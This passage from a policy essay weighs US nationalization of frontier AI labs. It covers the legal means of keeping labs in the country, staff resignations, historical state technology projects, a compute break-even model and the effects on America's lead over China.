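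The hypothetical conflict also involves only one lab, so its staff could join healthy rivals. If the government merged every American frontier lab and banned such work elsewhere in the country, researchers who quit would have to change fields, retire or move abroad. Fewer would probably leave, but many could afford to. The essay says that a surprising share of core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic's stock market listing will have added to their number.

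Researchers care about more than money. OpenAI attracted excellent people as a nonprofit, and a public project with a mission researchers believed in might too. But those who joined Anthropic because of its limits on military use are unlikely to believe in the mission of a project under the Pentagon. jhallard thinks the government may be able to wait until AI does most of the research, then take control with much less risk.

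### Why the companies probably couldn't leave

A lab facing nationalization might try to move to another country. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, argues that the president could stop this fairly easily with powers he already has, without a vote in Congress. Taking advanced AI chips out of the country counts as an export, even if the company keeps them, and the president controls the rules on exports. He could also declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, which almost any move abroad would involve.

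A lab couldn't move abroad in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan and the lab would need to move millions of chips. Smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time. The lab could abandon its American chips and start again elsewhere, but the government could press chipmakers not to supply it and cut it off from every bank that does business in the United States. Its executives could face arrest if it took the model weights, and Redwood Research doubts that it could compete without them, using only what its employees remember.

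This seems right about companies, at least while most of their computing is in the United States. Courts might not always agree that a lab's departure was an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, as the emergency law requires, but a lab could hardly move millions of chips while it waited for a ruling.

But keeping the company in the country doesn't make its staff work. The measures probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, and people who stay can resign, take a job outside AI or do less. jhallard writes that a government can install new leaders but can't make a researcher work 80 hours a week. The two essays are therefore compatible, because the state could keep the chips and the weights and still lose the people who know what to do with them next.

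### Secure sites, contracts and customers

A classified project needs buildings that ban phones and networks with no internet connection. Labs have some experience with this, because Claude was the first AI system on the military's classified network. But running a finished model on such a network is much simpler than training a new one. Researchers constantly download software, compare results and start experiments on machines in several states. On a separated network, someone has to inspect whatever comes in, so a tool that used to take a minute to install might take days.

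Moving the training would be even harder, because the labs rent much of their computing from companies that serve other customers in the same buildings. The government could clear whole sites for the project, displacing those customers, or accept weaker security for a while.

If a federal agency directly took over Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of computing contracts, Congress would have to appropriate the money or write an exception to the budget rules, and suppliers might demand new terms. The simplest solution is to keep the company in existence and transfer its shares to the government. The contracts would still bind the company, though suppliers would want to know whether the government would back its commitments.

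Customers, including some in the government, would quickly notice any interruption. The Pentagon was relying on Claude in its operations against Iran when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*, which cites a person familiar with the matter. Palantir's Maven, a military targeting system, also used workflows built with Claude. Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Private companies that have built their software around a model would presumably need about as long to replace it, so a project that wanted to drop its customers without much damage would have to keep serving them for at least six months.

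### Three earlier conversions

The US government has taken over private operations quickly before. How smoothly those takeovers went depended mainly on whether the same people kept doing the work.

| Conversion | Congress gave authority | Government took control | Who did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | August 1916 | December 28, 1917, until March 1, 1920 | Mostly the existing managers and workers | Congestion eased during 1918, but the government lost more than $1 billion |
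| Airport screening | November 19, 2001 | February 17, 2002 | A new federal workforce, in place by November 19, 2002 | The agency met its deadline, at a much higher cost than planned |
| Atomic program, from the Army to a civilian commission | August 1, 1946 | January 1, 1947 | Mostly contractors | Very few usable bombs in 1947, about 50 in 1948 |

President Wilson took over the railroads two days after he announced the takeover, because Congress had already given him the power to seize them in wartime. His administration pooled freight cars and sent traffic by the shortest routes, even when that took business from the railroad that had won it. Of the three cases, this is the closest to pooling the labs' chips, and it worked reasonably well.

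The government leased the railroads rather than buying them, and paid a yearly rent equal to their average operating income over three earlier years. A lease would be much cheaper than a $1.75 trillion purchase, but the railroad formula wouldn't suit a company like Anthropic, which has only just come close to covering its costs. Its owners paid for future profits, and a court would probably expect the rent to reflect those profits.

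The federal takeover of airport screening shows how long it takes to replace a workforce. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) 69 days after the September 11 attacks and gave it a year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport except five, where private screeners worked under federal supervision as a test. The TSA hired more than 50,000 people in time, but the cost of one recruiting contract rose from $104 million to $741 million, and the agency later had to dismiss more than a thousand screeners after background checks. In tests over the following years, federal and private screeners were about equally poor at finding weapons.

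The law also required screeners to be citizens, which excluded many of the people already doing the job. The TSA could replace them because a new screener needed only about 100 hours of training. Frontier AI researchers take much longer to train, so a citizenship rule would do far more damage to a lab.

The atomic program already belonged to the government, so its transfer was legally the easiest. Nearly 38,000 of the roughly 44,000 people who moved to the new Atomic Energy Commission worked for contractors, and most kept their employer. But Congress had spent a year arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, and many of the best scientists had left Los Alamos before the transfer. They probably left mainly because the war had ended and they had university jobs to return to, but the uncertainty over who would run the program probably contributed. When the commissioners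 inspected the stockpile in early 1947, they found almost no bombs ready for use.

A takeover of AI labs would combine the difficulties of all three cases: private owners, as with the railroads; new security rules, as with the airports; and dependence on scientists with other options, as in the atomic program.

The time periods in the table below are rough. The range for legislation is based on airport screening and the atomic program, and the clearance time is based on the official figure. The periods for secure sites, contracts and the effects of departures are guesses.

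| Cost | Likely length | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority from Congress | 2 to 12 months | A bill drafted in advance, or an emergency both parties recognize |
| Court challenges | First rulings in days or weeks, final ones in months or years | A clear law instead of a stretched reading of the Defense Production Act |
| Compensation | Years of argument over the price, but little delay to the work | Taking the shares first and paying later, with a price formula in the law |
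| Resignations and reorganized teams | 3 to 12 months, longer if whole teams leave | Contractor operation, cash for lost shares, familiar leaders and agreed limits on military use |
| Clearances | About 8 months | Temporary clearances, and letting people work while they wait |
| Exclusion of noncitizens | Permanent without a waiver | Waivers, faster citizenship and a large unclassified research program |
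| Secure sites and networks | 6 to 24 months | Converting existing buildings, and moving only the most sensitive work |
| Computing contracts | 1 to 12 months | Keeping the company as a legal entity, with a federal guarantee |
| Service to customers | At least 6 months to wind down | A separate commercial arm that keeps running |

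## What earlier state and private technology projects show about speed

The railroads, airports and atomic laboratories were already running when they changed hands, so they are a poor guide to how fast a state can build something new. People who want a government AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo instead. Both were fast, but for reasons that may not apply to AI, and other public projects have been much slower.

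### The Manhattan Project

The Army put Leslie Groves in charge of the atomic bomb project on September 17, 1942. The first test bomb exploded in New Mexico 34 months later, on July 16, 1945. Counting from the first advisory committee in October 1939 would double that time.

Groves made decisions quickly. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*, he bought 1,250 tons of uranium on his second day and approved the site for the Oak Ridge plants on his third. The Nuclear Museum reports that he also obtained AAA, the highest procurement priority.

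The Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices* describes a May 1942 review that found no front runner among the ways of making bomb material and recommended pursuing three methods of separating uranium, as well as reactors that made plutonium. Groves soon dropped one of the uranium methods, the centrifuge. That autumn a committee considered relying only on Ernest Lawrence's electromagnetic method at Berkeley, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. It was fortunate that the committee didn't, because no single method enriched enough uranium in time. The project later added a third method and ran the uranium through all three in turn.

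Private companies built and ran most of the plants. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to take on plutonium production, which was far outside its experience. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the firm's engineers reviewed the research for a week and thought regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. DuPont still accepted, for a fee of one dollar. It gave up any patents, and in return the government covered its losses and let it control the work. The government sent its letter of intent on December 1, 1942, the day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. DuPont's plant at Hanford delivered plutonium in early 1945.

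An AI lab would be unlikely to accept DuPont's terms. DuPont had other businesses and wanted to leave the atomic one as soon as the war ended, while AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. The historian Adam Tooze thinks the Manhattan comparison is misleading partly because today's main actors are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. The government also understood the science of the bomb, as Mint points out, whereas much of the AI expertise is inside the companies it would take over.

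### Apollo

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on July 20, 1969, five months before the deadline.

NASA's goal stayed the same throughout, and anyone could tell whether the agency had reached it. NASA considered several ways of getting to the Moon and in July 1962 chose to send a small lander down to the surface while the main spacecraft stayed in orbit. Its engineers could calculate how much weight and fuel each plan required, which is probably why it could commit so early. Groves's scientists were less able to predict which of their methods would work.

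NASA also saved time by testing all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight instead of adding them one at a time. It lost some of that time after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, and no American crew flew for the next 20 months.

Contractors did most of the work on Apollo, as they had on the bomb. They received between 80 and 90 percent of NASA's budget, and in the mid-1960s they had about ten employees on the space program for every one at NASA. Companies such as Boeing and Grumman built the rocket stages and the lander, while NASA set the requirements, checked the work and decided when to fly. No company was trying to reach the Moon on its own, and none had paying customers for Moon flights that it could lose.

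### The race to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project is a better test of public against private effort because a company tried to do the same job at the same time. The public project began in 1990, funded mainly by the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. It aimed to read all of the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and a maker of laboratory equipment founded Celera to do it in three years.

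The public scientists cut the genome into large pieces, worked out where each piece belonged, and then sequenced the pieces one by one. Celera shredded the whole genome at once, sequenced millions of fragments, and used powerful computers to put them in order. This was faster, but it was also riskier because human DNA is full of repeated passages that are easy to put in the wrong place.

The public project changed its schedule twice within a year of Celera's launch.

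| Date | Target for a rough draft | Target for the finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None | 2005 |
| October 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | Announced June 2000, published February 2001 | Declared complete April 2003 |

The 1998 dates come from *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. Smaglik's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* presents the earlier deadline as a response to Celera. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*, when the project moved the draft forward again, its leaders credited their efficient pilot phase, but some researchers also credited the race with Celera.

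Both explanations are plausible. Faster sequencing machines had just come onto the market, and public laboratories bought them too, so the project might have finished early without a rival. Increased US funding doesn't seem to explain the change. Annual figures in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* imply that it grew by 30 percent in the three years after 1998, compared with 37 percent in the three years before. But the Wellcome Trust sharply increased its support after Celera's announcement. The public scientists also began aiming for a rough draft first, which they could publish much sooner than a near-perfect sequence.

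Venter (2000), in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*, told Congress that Celera, the company he led, had given many people in the public Human Genome Project a new sense of urgency. He thought this was mostly good but warned that they might sacrifice quality to claim victory. He was not a neutral judge, but the public project did take three more years to turn its draft into a finished sequence.

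The Department of Energy says that only a small fraction of the Human Genome Project's $3 billion public budget went to sequencing human DNA. The budget also paid for research on diseases, mice, new technology and ethics. It is therefore unfair to say, as people often do, that Celera did the same work for about $300 million.

Celera also used the public project's data, which went online within 24 hours. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, estimate in *More on the sequencing of the human genome* (2003) that it supplied about 60 percent of the sequence data in Celera's analysis. Celera's own paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), implies a little over a third, probably because it counts the public data after trimming them to remove overlaps. In *The independence of our genome assemblies* (2003), Celera's scientists, including Adams and Sutton, reject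 the claim that they merely refined the public sequence. But by either count, Celera was faster partly because it had free access to the public data.

Celera stopped sequencing in 2001, while the public project went on to fill the gaps. For up to two years, Celera charged companies for data on about 1,700 genes that the public project hadn't yet sequenced. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with others and tracked what happened when Celera's restrictions ended. She found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. She doesn't conclude that Celera did more harm than good, because its entry may have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner.

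### NASA's own rocket and its commercial programs

In 2010, Congress ordered NASA to build the Space Launch System (SLS), a rocket for deep space, and wanted it ready by the end of 2016. It first flew in November 2022. Its second flight, the first with astronauts, took four people around the Moon in April 2026. The Space Review puts the cost of each rocket at $2.5 billion, not counting the crew capsule or ground systems.

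The planned improvements have gone worse. Boeing was due to deliver a more powerful upper stage in February 2021, but the date had slipped to April 2027 by the time of an inspector general's report (The Journal of Space Commerce, *NASA OIG Critical of Boeing in New Report*). In 2019 the engineering company Bechtel won a $383 million contract for a new launch tower, due in March 2023. In 2022 the inspector general expected the tower to cost $960 million and be ready no earlier than 2026 (Payload, *NASA OIG Uncovers More Cost, Schedule Overruns for ML-2*). NASA now plans to cancel or repurpose both, along with two other systems. The four contracts are worth $5.9 billion (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects After Mission Termination*, 2026).

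Private companies were doing this work as well, but NASA reimbursed their costs and added a fee, so they had little reason to economize. Congress and NASA also kept changing what they wanted. GAO's figures suggest that SLS isn't typical of NASA. Only two of the agency's 18 major projects in development fell further behind schedule in the past year, by two months in total, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026). Three had cost overruns, totaling $501.4 million.

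In 2006 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX fixed amounts for reaching milestones toward delivering cargo to the International Space Station. SpaceX also invested its own money and kept ownership of its Falcon 9 rocket. Falcon 9 first flew less than four years later, but its first cargo reached the station more than two years later than originally planned.

Using a cost model, NASA first estimated that Falcon 9 would have cost $3.98 billion under the agency's traditional methods and $1.70 billion under a more commercial approach. After visiting SpaceX and correcting the inputs, NASA lowered its estimates to $1.38 billion for a traditional contract and $443 million for a fixed-price one (*Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates*, 2011). SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million.

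The gap in the corrected estimates is smaller than it looks. The traditional figure includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, program support and unexpected costs, all of which the fixed-price figure leaves out. Without them, the comparison is

$900 million ÷ $443 million ≈ 2.

The model also assumes that the fixed-price team is more efficient and has stable requirements, so it can't be evidence that private teams are more efficient. SpaceX's reported spending is better evidence, but NASA didn't analyze in detail why it was so low. The estimates don't cover schedules.

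Fixed prices haven't kept NASA's newer Moon landers on schedule. In March 2026 the inspector general found that SpaceX's contract had grown by only 6 percent since 2021, but that NASA had failed to control the schedule, according to ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. NASA also hasn't always paid less for launches as rockets became cheaper to build. A study described in Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) found that NASA's payments to launch companies had been rising by about 4 percent a year.

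Hiring a second company has sometimes helped more than any contract term. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX, at fixed prices, to carry astronauts to the space station. SpaceX first did so in 2020, about three years late. Boeing's capsule didn't carry a crew until 2024, and NASA decided to bring it back without them. If NASA had hired only Boeing, it would still have been buying seats from Russia.

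### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began an eleven-year project to build computers that could reason. The project's researchers thought future machines would store knowledge as logical statements and use many processors at once to draw conclusions from them. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. In fiscal 1991 the 90 researchers at the project's own research center, ICOT, worked with about 500 people at subcontractors.

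The announcement alarmed other governments, and the United States and Britain started programs in response. By 1992 ICOT had built machines with about 1,000 processors in total, which ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* claims were the most powerful in the world for this kind of reasoning. But hardly anyone wanted them. According to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (1994), a committee that MITI set up rated the research highly but thought it too far from what the market needed for companies to sell it within a few years. Most of the software ran only on ICOT's own machines, while computer companies were starting to sell general-purpose parallel ones. The government then paid for two more years of work, largely to rewrite the software for ordinary computers.

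David Warren, a British computer scientist who evaluated Japan's Fifth Generation project, blamed its planning. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, he argues that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, with fixed phases, milestones and hardware. ICOT's overview describes a more flexible process, in which researchers planned each of three stages after seeing the results of the one before. This let them revise the details, but they kept the same basic approach for a decade. A *New York Times* article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* similarly concluded that the approach looked sensible in 1982, but that the industry had gone in another direction by 1992.

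Some defenders deny that the project failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say it was meant to do basic research for the whole world, not to make Japanese companies more competitive. The project trained many engineers, and Warren thinks it had a major scientific impact. Private investors made similar mistakes. Several American companies that sold specialized AI computers in the 1980s collapsed. But other American companies were investing in different machines, so the industry could change direction without waiting for a ministry to act.

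### The conditions side by side

The table compares these projects with frontier AI today. Some entries are matters of judgment, especially on how much of the science was known.

| Project | Fixed goal? | Science known at the start? | Private market? | Active rival? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | In theory, but unproven | No | Germany, as far as anyone knew | 34 months under Groves |
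| Apollo | Yes | Mostly | No | Soviet Union | Met its deadline |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Mostly | Small | Celera, from 1998 | Two years early |
| SLS | No, requirements changed | Yes | Yes, for smaller rockets | None with the same task | Nearly six years late |
| Falcon 9 and station cargo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Another NASA-funded company | Flew in under four years, cargo over two years late |
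| Fifth Generation | Loosely | No | Yes | Computer companies worldwide | Ran for eleven years and missed many aims |
| Frontier AI | No | Partly | Very large | Several private labs and China | — |

The three public projects that met or beat their deadlines, or moved very fast without a fixed one, all had a clear goal, and their scientists or engineers knew roughly what would count as a solution. The same was true of the vaccine program. Ownership of the equipment explains much less of the difference in speed, since contractors did most of the work on both Apollo and SLS.

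### Why famous projects are a misleading sample

People remember successful state projects far better than failed ones. Suppose that one in four ambitious state projects is fast and successful, and that people remember 80 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest. Then the share of successes among the projects they remember is

(0.8 × 0.25) ÷ (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.73.

Someone who judged from memory would think that such projects succeed nearly three times as often as they do.

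A clear goal and a strong rival are evidently not enough for a state project to succeed. The Soviet Moon program had both, as Apollo did, but its giant N1 rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. Germany's wartime nuclear program never produced a working reactor. Both programs had less money than their American counterparts, and the Soviet designers also spent years competing with each other for support.

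Examples of private success are just as selective. In 2006, NASA chose both SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler for its cargo program. Kistler failed to raise enough private money, and NASA ended their agreement the following year. A comparison of SLS with SpaceX leaves out Kistler and many other rocket companies that never reached orbit.

Nobody can tell from the Manhattan Project alone how much of its speed came from government control. The project also had secrecy, top priority for materials, companies willing to work for almost nothing, and many scientists who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. A peacetime AI project could copy the Manhattan Project's organization without getting the same cooperation. A private company given the same priority and unlimited money during a war might also have been very fast.

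### How much applies to AI

A government with money and priority over supplies might build a data center quickly, as the United States built Hanford. Finding better ways to train models is more like the work at ICOT, because researchers don't know in advance which approach will succeed, and private companies may change direction while a government project is still following its plan.

Trying several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did, would probably help less with AGI. The bomb scientists knew they needed a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, and could measure how close each method had come. AGI researchers can compare models on tests, but they can't tell from a better score how far they still have to go.

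No government in these cases took over the leading private developers of a technology while they were still competing with each other. The genome project came closest to testing public and private effort on the same task, and the government kept its own project going alongside Celera's. Celera used the public data, and the public scientists later adopted Celera's method for the mouse genome. A merger would have pooled their resources from the start, but it would also have removed the rival that may have pushed the public project to move faster.

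## Whether nationalization would speed up or slow down the democracies

A government that merged the leading American labs would gain chips at once and then lose time to lawsuits, security clearances and resignations. Whether the merger sped up the country's AI development overall would depend on how many chips the government gained, how long the interruption lasted and how fast the merged project grew afterwards.

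### A break-even model

Nobody appears to have published a model that combines these effects, so the one here is only an illustration. It compares a merged project's compute with what the leading private lab would have had if the government had left it alone. Suppose the merger multiplies the leading lab's compute by *k* but stops growth for *d* years, after which the project's compute grows *g′*-fold a year. Without the merger, the lab's compute would have grown *g*-fold a year.

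*T* years after growth resumes, the project has *k*·*g′*^*T* times the compute the lab started with, while the private lab would have had *g*^(*d*+*T*) times as much. The logarithm of the ratio between them is the project's lead:

ln *k* − *d*·ln *g* − *T*·(ln *g* − ln *g′*).

In the middle of Berg and Ho's range, consolidation gives the project *k* = 4.5 times the private lab's compute, a logarithmic lead of 1.50. If the project's compute then stays flat for half a year while the private lab's grows at a fivefold annual rate (*g* = 5), the lead falls by 0.80 to 0.70. The project still has twice the private lab's compute, which is about five months of growth at the private lab's rate. The private lab then catches up after about 3.1 years if the project's compute grows fourfold a year, or about 1.4 years if it grows threefold.

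A one-year halt puts the project behind from the start, because the break-even length is about 11 months (ln 4.5 / ln 5 ≈ 0.93 years). The table shows the project's compute as a multiple of what the private lab would have had.

| Halt | Yearly growth afterwards | When growth resumes | Three years later | When the two are level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3-fold | 2.0 | 0.4 | After 1.4 years |
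| 6 months | 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 | After 3.1 years |
| 6 months | 6-fold | 2.0 | 3.5 | Never, the lead grows |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 0.9 | 0.2 | Never, the project falls further behind |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 0.9 | 0.5 | Never, the project falls further behind |
| 1 year | 6-fold | 0.9 | 1.6 | After 7 months |

The sixfold rows show what extra public spending could achieve if it raised growth above the private rate. Chip supply makes sixfold annual growth nearly impossible to sustain. OpenAI had about 11 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so 4.5 times its compute is about half the world total, which has been growing 2.6-fold a year. A project that started with half the world's chips and grew sixfold a year would own all of them within about ten months. If it grew only as fast as the world total, it would lose its lead in 13 months.

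Private labs will reach the same limit later. Epoch AI expects that once the top labs hold most of the world's compute, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. It also expects compute growth to slow because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see returns before they commit more. Slower private growth would favor a merger. If both *g* and *g′* were 3, the project would still be ten months ahead after a half-year halt, and its lead wouldn't shrink.

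The gain also depends on the size of the merger. Merging the five best-equipped labs would give a *k* of about 3.5, and a nine-month halt would cancel the gain. Merging only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would give a *k* of about 2, and a five-month halt would cancel the gain.

In a partnership, the labs stay separate and keep working, so *k* is 1 and *d* is 0. If public help with power and permits raised the leading lab's growth from 5-fold to 5.5-fold a year, the lab would gain less than a month each year. If the merged project grew fourfold a year, the lab would still overtake it about two years after the project resumed work. An agency built from scratch wouldn't interrupt the labs either, unless it took chips they would have bought.

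### Why compute is not capability

Twice the compute doesn't make a model twice as good. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while compute has grown exponentially. Better methods account for part of that rise.

Suppose that improved methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that amounts to 15-fold growth a year. The merged project's doubled compute is then worth

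0.70 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years,

or about three months of progress instead of five. On the index, that is between three and four points, a little less than the difference between OpenAI's o1 and the o3 model it released four months later.

This assumes that research continues during the half-year halt. If research stops too, the lead when work resumes is only about three weeks. A lasting slowdown in research, with the project's methods improving twofold a year instead of threefold, would erase the advantage of doubled compute in about 21 months, even if the project's compute grew as fast as the private labs'. Pooling the labs' secrets would help at the start, but a 50 percent improvement in efficiency would gain less than two months.

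Labs also now use most of their compute outside the main training run on text. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this run's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026, while the share used for later training stages rose from about 5 percent to 55 percent. A merged project would therefore need good practice problems and experiments to make use of its extra chips. If AI agents could design those themselves, more chips would also speed up the search for better methods, and a merger would be worth more than these figures suggest.

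### Forethought's analysis and the replies

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed the same gains and losses, without putting numbers on them, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers merging all Western AGI projects or closing all but the leader. By "Western" they mostly mean American, and they count Google DeepMind as effectively American because most of its data centers are in the United States.

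They expect pooled compute to speed up American development. They weigh this against more bureaucracy, less innovation, and the possibility that China would speed up its own work or interfere with the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. They conclude the net effect is unclear. Their best guess is that a single project would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also doubt that it would make the United States much more likely to reach AGI before China, though they could be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond or the US government managed the merger unusually well.

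In a reply to Davidson and Hadshar, the researcher John Wentworth wrote that centralization "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress", which he thought was the most important point and one they had missed. He considered fusion energy a better example than the Manhattan Project, which had almost no earlier Western work to disrupt. In his account, many groups were trying different fusion designs in the 1960s, until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government fusion funding for about half a century.

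Other readers answered that fusion may have become centralized because it was hard, and that today's start-ups depend on magnets, materials and electronics that didn't exist in the 1960s. But one reader estimated that about half of the start-ups use other designs from that decade. If so, a lack of money probably held some of those designs back, though none has yet produced a working power plant.

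According to another reply, teams with identical computing power can progress at very different rates because thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and faulty training runs add up. If the quality of management at five labs varied like random draws from a normal distribution, the best would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A single project with average managers would lose that advantage. The government could put the best lab's managers in charge, but they would suddenly be running a project several times larger than their lab.

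One reader suggested that a single project might be faster because it could charge monopoly prices and, as the only employer, pay researchers less. The higher prices would help only if the project was short of money rather than chips, and the lower pay would give researchers another reason to leave. Nobody in the exchange estimated how large a slowdown would be, so Wentworth's objection is a reason to try lower values of *g′*, but not a basis for choosing a particular value.

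### The lead over China

A takeover could speed up American AI and still reduce the country's lead if China sped up more. It could also slow American AI but increase the lead if better security kept American methods away from Chinese labs.

Most measures put China six to nine months behind. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026), the federal testing office, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months in late 2026. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months as export controls tighten.

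Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, trailed the best American models in tests of cyberattack skills, although some observers thought China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the visible part of websites and apps. In the harder tests reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit browser software, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

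The gap is surprisingly small, given that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. At the 15-fold combined growth assumed above, that advantage would amount to a lead of about 12 months. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports a similar estimate of 13 months from the Institute for Progress. By that estimate, Chinese labs close roughly half the gap through distillation, or training their models on the output of American ones. Epoch AI notes that labs with little compute can also copy the leaders' innovations or find better methods of their own.

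According to the Institute for Progress, stopping distillation could add more than six months to the American lead, about twice what the merged project gains in the illustration. The government could attempt this without owning the labs. Anthropic claims that acting against distillation and evasion of export controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese rivals. A government project could go further and refuse to sell access to its models at all, but it would lose the revenue.

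### How China might respond

If China changed nothing, the merged project's three-month gain would widen the gap from six and a half months to between nine and ten. Hadshar and Davidson think China would respond, because a takeover would signal that Washington considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate it. One reader of their essay countered that China's incentive to steal a model depends on what the model can do rather than who owns it. If China is already trying as hard as it can, a takeover would provoke little extra effort.

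Theft of a model could erase the democracies' lead, however fast their research was. Another reader supposed that China would have a 50 percent chance of hacking a single project, but only a 33 percent chance against each of three labs because it would have to divide its effort. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses its model is 1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70 percent. For three labs to be as safe as one project, China's chance against each would have to be about 21 percent. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could provide strong enough security for several labs.

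China could also merge its labs, and its government has more power than America's to force a merger. Suppose a merger multiplied the compute of each country's leading project by 4.5, but took three months in China and six in America. If growth rates were the same in both countries and research continued in both, the gap between them would narrow by nearly two months, to less than five. But Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees China's dozens of strong labs as its main advantage over America's three leading ones. China might lose that advantage by merging them, and if only America merged its labs, one American project would compete with many Chinese ones.

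Merging labs wouldn't give China more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about a fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The software for Chinese chips is also poorly documented and unstable, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

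Washington has more control over China's access to advanced chips than Beijing does. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. Export decisions like that could easily affect the lead over China more than a merger would.

A blockade of Taiwan would do far more damage than faster Chinese research would. If nationalization raised the chance of a year-long blockade by ten percentage points, and a blockade stopped compute growth, the expected loss would be about five weeks of growth. An actual blockade would be much worse than that average, including for China, which also wants chips made in Taiwan.

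### What allies would add or withhold

Allies have little computing power to contribute, because less than a fifth of the world's total is outside the United States and China. If every other country except China added its chips to a project that already had all of America's, the project's compute would rise by a quarter, equal to less than two months of growth. Allied funding would also add little. The EU's €20 billion gigafactory fund would cover about a tenth of one year's cost of a project on NASA's scale.

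Allied suppliers matter much more, because they largely determine how fast a project can grow. They include Taiwan's chip plants, the South Korean companies that make most high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. These suppliers would presumably sell to the US government willingly, but the Defense Production Act couldn't make them put the government's orders first.

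These allies also help hold China back. The Institute for Progress wants the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, which would cost allied companies sales. Allied governments might be less willing to accept those losses if a nationalized project kept its models from them, as the June ban on foreign nationals did. Sites abroad could ease the shortage of grid connections, but the government would be reluctant to keep a secret project's weights in another country.

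A citizenship rule that pushed out foreign researchers could reduce the lead over China, because the American project would lose their work and China might gain it. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one six years later. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments, so they struggle to attract people back. The British government could also object to an American takeover of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

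### People who would welcome a slowdown

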